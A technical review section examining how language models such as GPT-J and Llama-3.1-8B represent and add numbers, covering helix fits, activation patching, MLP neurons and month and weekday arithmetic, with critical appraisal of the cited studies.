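In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared possible shapes more formally in the same three models. For each shape, they computed how probable the model's vectors would be if the numbers had that shape, averaged over all the ways of placing it in the space. This average penalizes a flexible shape unless that flexibility is needed to fit the data. The candidates included a line, a circle, a helix with one period, a pair of circles (which they call a torus) and a ribbon. The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily as the number grows, so unlike the pair of circles, it has a linear component.

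The ribbon did best in 1,208 of 1,457 such comparisons, the pair of circles in 230, and the plain one-period helix in two. The comparisons covered quantities such as operands, digits, carries and sums in addition and multiplication. In the addition task, with the vectors left unprocessed, the ribbon did best for both operands and the sum in all three models, except for the second operand in Pythia, where a smooth curve with no periodic component did best. The pair of circles often did best for single digits of the answer, where there is no overall size to represent.

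These results support a combination of waves and a trend. They don't settle whether the trend is a line or a slow wave, because Kumar and colleagues only considered pairs of circles whose periods differed by at most a factor of six. This ruled out pairing a circle of period 10 with one of period 100. The four-period helix wasn't a candidate either, so the ribbon's changing radius may make up for missing periods. Kumar and colleagues also took all their vectors from the equals sign, where the model is already preparing its answer, and they suggest that this might produce the changing radius.

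The helix may instead be a by-product of separate codes for the two digits. A circle for the units digit and a direction that rises with the tens digit would together look much like a helix. Kumar and colleagues tested this by removing the directions that encode an operand's digits and checking whether the evidence for the operand's own shape grew. It grew in only 25 of 124 cases, and they classify the other 99 shapes as inherited from the digits. But the two digits determine the number, so removing them also removes much of the model's information about the number as a whole. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this can make their method wrongly classify a shape as inherited.

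The evidence for short-period circles at the operands is strong, and the evidence for some additional record of size is fairly good. Whether that record is a line, a slow wave or a bent curve remains open. Llama would be a good model to test because it has single tokens for numbers up to 999. Over that range, the correlation between the number and a sine of period 100 shrinks from −0.78 to −0.08, so a regression could distinguish a line from a slow wave much more easily. GPT-J is less suitable because its main direction of variation jumps at 100.

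### Tasks other than addition

If the helix captures everything GPT-J represents about a number, it should work equally well for other calculations. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it again for five more tasks, using the same four periods. Each figure is again the largest rise in the correct logit at any layer.

| Task | Real vector | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
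| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 for x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

Results for subtraction are similar to those for addition, with the helix restoring 95% of the full effect and clearly beating PCA. The helix falls behind PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so GPT-J must be using some variation among the number vectors that the helix leaves out. GPT-J got most of these problems right (97.8% of the integer divisions, 80.0% of the multiplications and 95.6% of the equations), so poor performance by the model doesn't explain the gap.

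For integer division, the helix does no better than the polynomial, so the short waves seem to add nothing to a smooth representation of size. This makes some sense, because a number's rough size is often enough to find how many times five goes into it. The polynomial also comes close to the helix on multiplication. On both tasks, PCA restores considerably more than either, so the missing information is probably neither a smooth trend nor a wave with one of the helix's four periods.

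The equation is different because its answer is a, so GPT-J only has to copy the number. It could do so by recognizing the token without using its value. The helix and PCA both leave about 30% of the effect unexplained here, with little difference between them.

The helix's apparent success in the parity row is weak evidence that GPT-J uses the period-2 wave for this task. A degree-nine polynomial can't alternate between even and odd numbers, yet it restores 0.88 of a possible 0.98. Parity has only two answers, so removing the evidence for the wrong one may be enough to raise the right one. The shuffled control would have tested this, but Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it only for addition.

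The table also gives weak evidence that the line carries some useful information about size. Adding the line to the circles raises the score in every task except parity, where size is irrelevant and the score stays about the same. The increases are small, between 0.22 and 0.53.

In their abstract, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the helix "strongly causally implicated" in addition and subtraction but only "causally relevant" to integer division, multiplication and modular arithmetic. This seems fair for the first three but generous for modular arithmetic, which they tested only through parity.

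### Why not just add along a line?

Addition is linear, so a model with an accurate number line could in principle add by laying two lengths end to end. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles because circles protect the answer from errors. They compare the circles to the decimal digits people use for exact sums, and the line to a slide rule, which is only as accurate as its markings.

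Their evidence is the test mentioned at the start. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's number vectors after the first layer, with an R² of 0.997. Adding along this line solved fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J solved more than 80%.

The line fits well but performs badly because an R² of 0.997 still leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained. For the numbers from 0 to 99, that means a typical error of about 1.6 per number and 2.2 for a sum of two. The sum is right only if its error is smaller than 0.5. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, that happens about 18% of the time, which agrees with the experiment. To reach 80% accuracy, the line would need an R² of about 0.9999.

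Circles can help because they only need to be accurate relative to their own period, not the whole range of numbers. Suppose a model's slowly varying components place 27 + 48 at 77 instead of 75. If the period-10 circle correctly gives a final digit of 5, the nearest match to 77 is 75. The circle can correct any error smaller than 5 this way. A larger error would lead to another number ending in 5, such as 65 or 85, and GPT-J's most common mistakes are off by exactly 10.

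The experiment supports only part of the conjecture. It shows that this particular line is too imprecise, but Kantamneni and Tegmark compared it with GPT-J as a whole and did not report the same addition test on the fitted circles, which come from the same vectors and have errors of their own. GPT-J's later layers might also make the linear component more precise before using it. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the test as preliminary and leave to future work the question of whether language models contain real error-correcting codes. They mention grid cells, neurons in the brain that represent an animal's position with repeating patterns, as a possible model for such codes.

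Two other findings are consistent with the conjecture but don't prove it. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights, the model had no short-period Fourier components, and all its errors were small enough that a period-10 circle could have corrected them.

Wen and colleagues studied errors in Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column as a continuous quantity that the model has to round down, so 1.51 becomes a carry of 1. In their account, the model makes a mistake when random noise pushes this quantity past a whole number. The errors occurred mostly where the true quantity was close to a whole number. Imprecise continuous quantities can thus plausibly cause wrong sums in a real model, but Qwen3-4B writes its answers digit by digit, and the study doesn't test whether representing numbers on circles prevents such errors.

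## How does GPT-J build the helix of the sum?

If GPT-J adds 27 and 48 by moving around a helix, the vector at the equals sign should contain helix(75) at some layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the helix of the sum, then for the attention heads, MLPs and neurons that could have produced it.

They number GPT-J's 28 layers from 0 to 27. In their reconstruction, the model solves 27 + 48 in four steps:

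1. It represents 27 and 48 as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the equals sign.
3. MLPs 14–18 combine them into helix(75), with some help from attention.
4. MLPs 19–27 and a few late attention heads turn helix(75) into logits.

The patching experiments on the operands support the first step. The third step, where the addition happens, has the least direct evidence.

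### The sum at the equals sign

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the sum's helix by fitting the helix formula to the vectors at the equals sign, with B(a + b) in place of B(a). The fitted vector depends only on the sum, so 27+48, 30+45 and 1+74 all get the same one. They then tested the fit by patching, as they had for the operands.

The formula has only nine basis values, but it did about as well as the first 27 principal components, and better at some layers. A fit with separate helices for a, b and a + b would also have 27 basis values. The sum's helix also worked well in Pythia-6.9B, but less well in Llama-3.1-8B.

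This is good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum in much the same form as the operands, but weak evidence about how it computes the sum. Any method that produces the right answer must eventually represent the sum at the equals sign, and either a memorized table of sums or trigonometry could produce helix(75) there. The rest of the argument therefore depends on what the individual components do.

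### Total, direct and indirect effects

Activation patching also works on single components. Suppose we store MLP 18's output at the equals sign in 27+48= and patch it into 31+48=. The resulting rise in the logit of 75 is the total effect of MLP 18.

The stored vector can raise that logit in two ways. Its direct effect is its own contribution to the logit, since it stays in the residual stream until the end. Its indirect effect comes through later heads and MLPs, which read the changed residual stream and produce different outputs.

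Path patching separates a component's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. It inserts the stored vector but keeps the outputs of all later components as they were in the unpatched run of 31+48=. The inserted vector can then affect the logits only directly, so the rise that remains is the direct effect. If the total effect were 2.0 and the direct effect 0.5, a quarter of MLP 18's contribution would reach the logits directly and the rest would pass through later layers.

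A component with a mostly direct effect is probably writing the answer, while one with a mostly indirect effect is computing something that other components use. Researchers can also isolate the path between two components to test whether one uses the other's output.

### What the attention heads do

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each layer, but addition depends on a small number of them. Patching 20 heads together produced more than 80% of the effect of patching all 448.

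Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by what they output and where the output goes. They gave every head two scores, where DE is the direct effect and TE the total effect:

operand score = (1 − DE/TE) · E(a, b) / E(a, b, a+b)

sum score = (DE/TE) · E(a+b) / E(a, b, a+b)

E(a, b) is the effect that remains when fitted helices for the two operands replace the head's real output, and the other two E terms work the same way. If 10% of a head's effect is direct and its operand helices recover 90% of what all three helices recover, its operand score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and its sum score can't be much above 0.1. Such a head evidently carries operands to later layers. Heads with neither score high went into a mixed group.

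| Role | Heads | Layers | Attend mainly to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the operands | 11 | 9–14, also 16 and 18 | the operands | helices for a and b, mostly used by later MLPs |
| Output the sum | 5 | 24–26, one in 19 | the last token | helix for a + b, straight to the logits |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | the operands and the last token | all three helices, used by later MLPs |

To check the sorting, they restricted each head to its role. The operand heads could output only fitted helices for a and b. The sum heads could output only a fitted helix for a + b and could not affect later components. With four heads in the mixed group, this version kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs. Since those 20 heads account for a little over 80% of the effect of all heads, the description covers roughly two thirds of attention's contribution to addition.

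They also sorted the heads without a mixed category, so every head had to either carry operands or write the sum to the logits, and none could supply later MLPs with a helix for the sum. The restricted heads still kept 70% of the effect. Attention therefore seems to play at most a small part in combining the operands, leaving most of that work to the MLPs.

The mixed heads may be the exception. Path patching showed that one in layer 18 takes input from both operand heads and earlier MLPs, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say it may help create the sum's helix. By contrast, one of the sum heads in layer 24 depends mainly on earlier MLPs, as expected if it only passes on a sum they have computed.

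### Which MLPs build the sum?

Patching individual MLPs at the equals sign showed that 11 of the 28 (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) are enough to restore 95% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a stricter threshold for the MLPs than for the heads because there are few MLPs and they contribute much more.

For each of the 11 MLPs, they measured how much of the total effect remains when a fitted helix for the sum replaces the MLP's output, and how much of the total effect reaches the logits directly. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix fits the outputs increasingly well, and most of the effect is indirect. From MLP 19 on, the helix fits less well, and more of the effect is direct. They conclude that the earlier group builds the sum's helix and the later group translates it into an answer.

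Of the listed MLPs, four (14, 16, 17 and 18) build the helix of the sum and seven translate it into logits. The worse helix fit in the later group is consistent with this account, because an MLP can raise the logit of 75 and lower those of competing answers without producing another helix.

But MLP 14 might do all the combining, with MLPs 16 to 18 only amplifying a sum already in the residual stream. The outputs of MLPs 16 to 18 would look like helix(75) whether they helped compute the sum or only amplified it. To tell which was happening, Kantamneni and Tegmark had to look at the MLPs' inputs, which meant examining single neurons.

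### What the neurons read

GPT-J has 458,752 MLP neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's total effect from a gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the logit of the right answer changes with the neuron's value. Multiplying it by the difference in the neuron's value between the two prompts gives the approximate effect. One backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons.

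They kept the most important neurons and fixed the rest at their average values. With 4,587 neurons kept, or 1% of the total, GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts. Nearly three quarters of these neurons are in the 11 MLPs from the previous step, which contain only 39% of all neurons, so both methods identify broadly the same MLPs as important.

Fixing some additional neurons at their average values raised the correct answer's mean logit without improving accuracy, a result that is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it raises the logit a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Because of this, they switched from logits to accuracy for this part of the study.

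Before a neuron applies its curve, it has a preactivation, which is its weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream. If the residual stream at the equals sign consists of helices for a, b and a + b, every preactivation must be a weighted sum of their basis values. The preactivations did vary periodically with the operands and the sum. As functions of a + b, their most common periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same four as in the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fitted this formula to each of the 4,587 neurons:

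N(a, b) = Σ c(t) · t + Σ c(T, t) · cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T)

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for each of the four periods. The numbers c(t) and c(T, t) set the strength of each term, and d(T, t) sets where each wave peaks. The formula uses these 27 adjustable numbers to fit a neuron's preactivation on up to 10,000 problems.

Suppose a neuron's preactivation has only one term, a wave of period 10 in a + b with its peak at 5. The preactivation is highest whenever the sum ends in 5, and it is the same for 27 + 48 and 31 + 44 because both equal 75. If it instead has one wave in a and another in b, it generally differs between these two problems. The fitted strengths of the terms can therefore distinguish a neuron that responds to the sum from one that responds to the operands separately.

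When fitted preactivations replaced the real ones, with all other neurons still at their averages, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values, which would mean solving about 60% of the prompts instead of 80%. The formula fitted the more important neurons better than the less important ones. It clearly captures much of what these neurons respond to, but the lost performance is substantial, and some of it might depend on inputs that aren't helical.

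For each of the 11 MLPs, Kantamneni and Tegmark then calculated what share of the wave strength in its top neurons belongs to a + b. Neurons up to layer 18 rely mainly on waves in a and b, while those from layer 19 on rely mainly on waves in a + b and affect the logits more directly. This boundary, which also appeared in the MLP outputs, is evidence against the idea that MLP 14 does all the combining and the next few MLPs only amplify the result.

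When later neurons respond strongly to a wave in a + b, some earlier component must have combined the operands nonlinearly. The operands run from 0 to 99, which is a whole number of cycles for all four periods, so the waves in a, in b and in a + b are uncorrelated over the full grid of problems. No function of a added to a function of b therefore contains any wave in a + b. This conclusion holds whether or not GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm. The linear terms couldn't have shown it, because the linear part of the sum is just the linear parts of a and b added together, and a neuron that responds linearly to both operands automatically responds to their sum.

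About 700 of the 4,587 neurons do most of the writing of the answer, accounting for 80% of the group's direct effect on the logits, and 84% of those 700 come after layer 18. Kantamneni and Tegmark used the logit lens to see which answers each one raises and lowers. The pattern was usually periodic, often with the same period as the strongest a + b wave in the neuron's preactivation. For example, a neuron that responds to the last digit of the sum tends to raise every answer with a particular last digit. However, the patterns were too complicated for simple sines and cosines, so the match in period is the better-supported part of the finding.

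### Why GPT-J misses by ten

If this reconstruction is right, it should help explain the model's mistakes. More than half of GPT-J's roughly 1,950 wrong answers are numbers, and most of those are off by exactly 10 (45.7% too small, 27.9% too large).

Lost carries could explain the answers that are 10 too small, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for them. A carry can be lost only when the units digits add up to 10 or more, as 7 and 8 do. If lost carries caused these errors, such digit pairs should be more common among them than among other errors. A chi-squared test showed no significant difference.

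They regard this as falsifying the carrying hypothesis, and the numbers support the conclusion that lost carries are not the main cause. At least 445 answers must have been exactly 10 too small. If lost carries explained all of them, the units digits would add up to at least 10 in every one of those problems, compared with 45% of all possible digit pairs. In a sample this large, even an excess of ten percentage points would probably have shown up, but the test could have missed a small contribution from lost carries.

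The Clock algorithm has no separate carrying step that could go wrong, because the angle on the period-100 circle already includes the carry. The result is therefore what we would expect from the algorithm, though other methods without a carrying step would fit it too. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, Wen and colleagues traced most errors to the carry.

After ruling out carrying, Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J builds the sum's helix correctly but makes errors when converting it into an answer. They removed the straight-line trend from the model's final logits for the answers 0 to 198 and found that the strongest remaining wave most often has a period of 10, so it also raises the logits of the answers 10 above and 10 below the right one. The trend almost always slopes downwards, which favours smaller answers. They think this bias also explains why GPT-J has more trouble with large operands.

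The evidence that the errors arise in the reading stage is weak, though. The carry test rules out only one way the building stage could fail. If MLPs 14–18 put the sum slightly off its correct position on the period-100 circle, the answer could be off by 10 with the last digit still right and no carry involved. The same periodic logits would then produce the same errors.

A more direct test would take the vector after layer 18 on problems that GPT-J gets wrong and check which sum that vector encodes. Feucht and colleagues did something similar in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months. They took the internal result from questions the model had answered incorrectly and patched it into ordinary addition prompts, and the model then gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly on the original question and made its mistake afterwards. Kantamneni and Tegmark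 report no comparable test for GPT-J.

### The multiplication nobody has isolated

According to the experiments, neurons up to layer 18 mainly read the operands, and their MLPs output something close to helix(a + b). The Clock algorithm would produce this output using the trigonometric identity for cos(A + B), which multiplies cosines and sines of one operand's angle by those of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark hypothesize that GPT-J does this, but they say they could not isolate the computation in the model. They note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in their small network either.

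The measurements don't show what the neurons' activation function does, though it is the only part of GPT-J's MLP that can multiply input values together. The neuron formula describes preactivations, the values before each neuron applies this function. The helix for the sum describes the output of a whole MLP, after it has added up the contributions of 16,384 neurons.

A multiplication would leave a recognizable trace there, because a product of two cosines is always a mixture of two waves:

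cos A · cos B = ½ · cos(A + B) + ½ · cos(A − B)

For 27 and 48 on the period-10 circle, the left side is −0.31 × 0.31, or about −0.10. On the right, cos(A + B) is −1 and cos(A − B) is 0.81, which gives the same result. Only cos(A + B) is useful for addition, because cos(A − B) depends on the difference between the operands. The Clock's identity removes cos(A − B) by subtracting sin A · sin B.

Gromov's squaring neurons produced the same two waves, one in a + b and one in a − b, from a sum of cosines. Any other activation function also produces them in equal amounts, so different neurons have to cancel the unwanted wave in a − b. To isolate this step, one could look for both waves in the neurons of MLPs 14–18 after the activation function, then check that the wave in a − b disappears when the layer sums its neurons' outputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted formula has no term for a − b, so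 they could not have used it to detect any of this wave left in later layers. Any leftover wave might account for part of the missing quarter of performance.

It would also help to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza algorithm, whose logits depend on a − b. In the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, attention multiplies the operands' representations, but in GPT-J it mostly seems to pass them on without multiplying them. A helix for a plus a helix for b, with no product terms, fits the operand heads well. GPT-J's MLPs therefore start with something like a sum of the two operands' vectors, as the MLP in a Pizza network does. The resemblance is incomplete, because different heads in GPT-J can write a and b into different directions and so keep them separate. "Clock" here means that the model adds angles, and the evidence doesn't establish that it adds them by the method found in small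 transformers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark accept much of this. They cite the Pizza algorithm, and the work of Yip and colleagues on how its neurons double an angle, as signs that even a one-layer transformer can solve the task in several ways. They write that the Clock algorithm, if language models do use it, could be one method among several. In a blog post, Subhash Kantamneni goes a little further and says that language models likely couple multiple algorithms together. Their paper's conclusion that language models use the Clock algorithm is nevertheless stronger than the experiments allow. The experiments support a helix for each operand, a helix for the sum, and a nonlinear step between them that happens mainly in MLPs 14–18. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer the trigonometry from the inputs and outputs of that step.

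The tests also checked the parts of the circuit separately. One experiment replaced the outputs of attention heads with fitted versions, another replaced the outputs of MLPs, and a third replaced the preactivations of neurons, while other parts of GPT-J kept their real values. Losses of a fifth or a quarter at each stage could add up if all the fitted versions ran together. The evidence for the whole account would be much stronger if GPT-J could still add with every important component replaced by its formula.

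In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues later narrowed the search for the combining step to a single MLP, in layer 18, and singled out 28 of its neurons.

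## Which neurons of Llama-3.1-8B do the adding?

A helix for the sum restored less of the answer at the equals sign in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama probably uses modified algorithms, possibly because it has gated MLPs, which the other two models lack, but they did not investigate further. Feucht and colleagues later traced much of Llama's addition to a small group of neurons in one of these MLPs. The model uses these neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

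### What a gated neuron can do

A gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a curve. If h is the vector that the MLP receives, the neuron adds

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

to the residual stream. The gate vector g and the up vector u determine what the neuron reads, and the down vector d determines where it writes. SiLU is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones towards zero. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76 and SiLU(−2) is −0.24.

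The Clock algorithm needs products such as cos A · cos B, where A and B are the operands' angles on a circle. A gated neuron can come close to this if g reads cos A and u reads cos B. The curve distorts the first factor, but a second neuron can correct the distortion, because

SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x

holds exactly. If the second neuron has the same u but the opposite g and d, the pair together writes the undistorted product. The two identities for cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) contain four products, so eight neurons would be enough for one circle. GPT-J's neurons, which take only one weighted sum each, have to obtain such products indirectly, from the bend in their curve.

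### Tracing the sum to layer 18

Feucht and colleagues used four tasks. One was plain addition of numbers from 1 to 100. The other three were questions such as what month is six months after August, what day is three days after Friday, and what time it will be four hours after 13:00. The offset is the number of months, days or hours to add.

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector, which may carry the month, the offset and other information. To separate these, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions that carry just one of them. Suppose the first prompt is "two months after April" and a second prompt is "six months after October". If we transfer only the starting month from the second prompt to the first, the model should answer December, two months after October.

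The search begins with a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R. It replaces the first prompt's vector h₁ with

h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₂ is the vector from the second prompt. This swaps the components along the chosen directions and leaves everything else as it was. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, but not the model, until as many training pairs as possible produce the predicted answer. The score is the share of test pairs that do.

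Feucht and colleagues ran this search at the last token, before and after the MLP in every layer, with up to 16 directions. These are the best results before and after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
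| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

(For addition, the starting point and the offset are the two operands.)

The score for the starting month falls by about 80 points just after the MLP. The month is probably still in the residual stream, because an MLP only adds to the stream. But changing the month at this point no longer changes the answer, presumably because the MLP has already used it. So the model probably combines the two inputs at layer 18.

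A search this flexible could find directions that work as a patch even though the model doesn't normally use them. Testing on new pairs is only a partial safeguard, since there are just 98 weekday prompts and most test pairs must combine prompts that also appeared in training. Switching off neurons is a better check because it doesn't require any learned directions.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's down vector lies in the directions that carry the answer. A score of 1 means the whole vector lies in those directions, and a random vector would score about 0.06. In the addition task, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye.

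The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of them were among the 28 addition neurons, even though the searches for the four tasks were separate.

They then set the 28 neurons to zero, set all the other neurons in the MLP to zero, or reversed the sign of the 28. The results below are for offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed |
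|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

The neurons also matter when the wording changes. On prompts like "Today is Friday. In three days, what day will it be?", setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 50.0%.

Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than removing the neurons because the reversed neurons support wrong answers. Reversal turns an arrow by 180°, which on a circle of period 10 moves the answer's last digit by 5.

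The 86.4% was measured with attention and the MLPs in the other 31 layers working normally, so it doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. Without those neurons, the model still solves about a quarter of the sums, while guessing among the possible sums would get about 0.5% right, so other parts of Llama must contribute something to the addition.

When only the 28 neurons remain in the MLP, the additional errors occur mostly where both operands are large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some long-period neurons, which would help determine the size of the answer.

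### One cluster for each period

Each neuron's activation, averaged over all problems with the same sum, rises and falls as the sum increases. The 28 neurons form six clusters, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues compared each neuron's down vector with the sine and cosine directions that their probes found for every period from 2 to 150. Each neuron writes most strongly to the circle with the same period as its activation.

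This supports the two longest periods, 50 and 100, for which the probe evidence alone is less clear. The probes showed a sharp signal at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, but at longer periods the signal was spread over many neighbouring values. Feucht and colleagues focused on 50 and 100 partly because they fit base ten.

The clusters suggest another reason why Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix fitted Llama's sums less well. Their helix used four circles, none with period 20 or 50. If Llama writes the sum to six circles, a fit with four will miss part of it, whether or not the MLPs are gated. Refitting the sum with all six periods would test this.

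Feucht and colleagues illustrate the computation by asking what time it is four hours after 18:00. The table gives the angles for the first four periods.

| | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 324° |
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 22 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |

Each neuron in the period-5 cluster has a fixed arrow on the period-5 circle, given by its down vector. The neuron's activation scales the arrow, and a negative activation reverses it. The six neurons' arrows add up to one pointing to about 144°, so no single neuron has to compute that angle. When Feucht and colleagues kept the offset fixed and changed the starting hour, the combined arrow moved round the circle roughly as it should. The combined arrows of the clusters for periods 2, 10 and 20 also point in the right directions for this question.

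The clusters for periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive here, which leaves the explanation incomplete. The numbers 2, 22 and 42 have the same position on all four shorter circles, so the neurons for those circles can't distinguish 22:00 from 02:00. Llama must get that information elsewhere, perhaps from long-period neurons below the threshold or from a linear component.

### Split and mixed neurons

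Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons combine their inputs in two ways. In a split neuron, the gate vector responds mostly to one input and the up vector mostly to the other. For example, the gate vector of one period-5 neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. Its up vector responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven. The product is therefore large for the problem "six hours after 15:00".

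Multiplying two waves also produces an unwanted wave in the difference between the inputs, which the other neurons in the cluster have to cancel. These neurons seem to cancel it reasonably well, since the combined arrow for period 5 points in roughly the right direction. Feucht and colleagues only hypothesize that split neurons help Llama use the multiplication in its gated MLPs.

In a mixed neuron, both vectors read both inputs. One such neuron, with period 10, responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. A mixed neuron can also help with addition. If both vectors read cos A + cos B, the product of the two readings contains 2 · cos A · cos B, much as in Gromov's squaring neurons.

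For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons counted as split. The criterion is fairly loose, because it only requires each of the two vectors to read one input at least 50% more strongly than the other. A neuron whose two vectors both read the offset more strongly would also count, so fewer than 17 may actually multiply the starting hour by the offset.

In plain addition, all 28 neurons are mixed. The search also separated the operands much less successfully there, with scores of about 62% and 64% before the MLP. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the operands are already more "fused" at that point. Llama might have started adding before layer 18. Alternatively, attention might copy both operands into the same directions, since 27 + 48 and 48 + 27 have the same answer and the model doesn't need to represent their order. The MLP would then receive something like the sum of the two operands' vectors,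 as it does in a Pizza network. In either case, the clearest signs of multiplication come from questions about clocks and calendars rather than from plain addition, which the gated MLPs were supposed to explain.

Two neurons with period 2 respond to the parity of the numbers being added. One fires when an even and an odd number are added, and the other fires only when both numbers are even. They push the residual stream in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero at the last token in the months task, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The simple score from the start of the report predicts this kind of error, because the period-2 circle contributed most of 75's lead over 74.

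### Why August plus six is fourteen

To add six months to August, a model could place the twelve months around a circle and move six steps on to February, which is simpler than adding in base ten and then subtracting 12. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use these circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed the vector at the token for the starting day or month, moving its position on the circle and replacing everything else in the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole vector from another prompt. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. They concluded that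 the models use these circles to do modular addition.

The experiments show that later layers read the starting month from the circle, but a model could read "August" there and then convert it to the number 8. Having the circle also isn't enough to answer month questions correctly. GPT-2's months lie on a circle, yet it answered only 10 of 144 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

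Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle at the last token, where Llama combines the inputs. They found it with probes in all layers at the starting month's token. They couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although patching could already transfer the answer after layer 18. They searched only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed a weaker circle.

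Patching between tasks gives much stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues took the answer's components from 6+8= at layer 18 and inserted them into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Patching worked in at least 40% of cases in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the unpatched model answers such questions correctly.

Patching in the other direction, from months into plain sums, produced 14 and occasionally 114. More than 60% of these patches gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and the extra 100 also appeared with weekdays and hours.

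The most telling cases are pairs of sums that lead to the same month. Both 9 and 21 stand for September, so they would occupy the same point on a circle of period 12. After patching, Llama gave 9 for one and 21 for the other. The vector at layer 18 must therefore contain the ordinary sum, before the model removes the extra 12. Later layers turn 14 into February, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how.

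Llama's mistakes fit this account too. With offsets of up to twelve months, it correctly answered every question whose answer fell in the same calendar year, but only about two thirds of those whose answer fell in the next. Addition on a circle of months would treat the step from December to January like any other. But this difference may depend on the prompt. The closely related Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 questions right when Engels and colleagues worded the question differently and counted only the highest-scoring month as the answer.

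*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* cites the shared neurons as a general and reliable addition circuit, the kind of mechanism that could justify trusting a model on new problems. The experiments are stronger evidence that the circuit is general than that it is reliable. Keeping only these neurons in the MLP lowers scores by several points on most tasks. Even if the circuit adds correctly, a later step can make the answer wrong, as often happens with months.

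### Weekdays and the limits of steering

The weekday results are harder to interpret, because weekdays have no agreed numbering. Feucht and colleagues first counted Monday as 1, but the patched sums came out too high by 4, so they counted Monday as 5 instead. In a different experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. They acknowledge that this is messy and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days. The ablations still show that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays, but the weekday results are weaker evidence for base-ten addition than the month results, because the numbering was chosen after seeing the results and differed between experiments.

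That other experiment, the steering test, moved only the vector's components on the circles that the probes had found in plain addition. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July, so moving the vector to the angles for 6 should produce June. On average, this worked in all four tasks, even though the probes had not been trained on months or weekdays.

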